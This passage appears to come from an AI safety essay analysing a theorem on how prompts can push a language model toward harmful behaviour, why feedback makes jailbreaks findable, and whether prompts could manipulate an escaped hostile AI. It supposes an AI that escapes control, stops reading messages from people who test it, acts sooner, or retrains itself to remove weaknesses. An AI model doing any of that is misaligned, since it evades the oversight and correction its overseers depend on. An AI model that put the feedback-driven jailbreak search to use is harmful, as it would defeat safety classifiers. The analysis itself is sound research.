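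The proof treats a model's output as a blend of text from two sources, one of good behaviour and one of bad. It assumes that the bad source has some weight, however small, and that the two sources' text differs enough for a prompt to favour one over the other.

Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the good source. Each sentence then doubles the odds that the model continues like the bad source. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are more than 1,000 to 1. If the bad source were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

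But the prompt can only make the model behave like the bad source. If that source gives out a dangerous recipe 70 per cent of the time, a longer prompt pushes the model towards 70 per cent, not certainty. The commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* therefore had to withdraw the claim that, under the theorem, a prompt can make any possible behaviour as likely as one wants. The commenter still thought that, in practice, the probability usually rises high enough for a jailbreak to work.

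The theorem also applies to behaviours other than refusal. If a hostile language model had a small tendency to surrender and met the theorem's assumptions, some prompt would make it more likely to surrender, whatever its goals. This gives some support to premise 3. However, a real system may not meet the assumptions. The same commenter suggested that the proof might not cover a language model combined with monitoring and feedback, because the combination is no longer just a language model. The theorem also treats the model as a blend of two fixed sources, which is a poor description of a system that learns as it works.

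### Why a prompt that exists may be too hard to find

The theorem says that suitable prompts exist, but not how to find them, and passwords show how much that matters.

A random password of 12 characters, drawn from the 94 printable ones on a standard keyboard, has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 15 million years. But if the lock clicked whenever an intruder got the next character right, that feedback would let them find the same password one character at a time, in at most 12 × 94 = 1,128 tries.

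Finding jailbreaks depends on feedback in the same way. The institute could see how GPT-5.6's classifiers responded and adjust its attacks, whereas FAR.AI used fixed attacks on the same model and found nothing. Jailbreaks are easier to find than passwords in that many different prompts may work, and a trick that succeeds once often suggests others.

The commenter also pointed out that jailbreaks would stop being a problem if the shortest one were longer than the text a model can read at once, or too long for anyone to find in practice. But in the commenter's view, the amount of text that models can read has been growing much faster than the minimum length of jailbreaks.

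The main difficulty in manipulating a hostile AI may be getting enough tries. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had up to 25 per request. If the tries were independent, a 50 per cent success rate over 25 tries would mean only about a 2.7 per cent chance on each. An AI that noticed the first attempt could stop reading messages from that source, or take the attempt as a reason to act sooner.

People might get around this if they had kept a copy of the AI's weights. They could search for a working prompt on the copy, with full access to its internals and as many tries as they liked, and then use it once on the system that had escaped. The prompt would still have to reach that system, and the notes and history the system had built up since might stop it from working. People would also have to act quickly, because a capable AI might retrain itself to remove such weaknesses, and the prompt might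 then have no effect.
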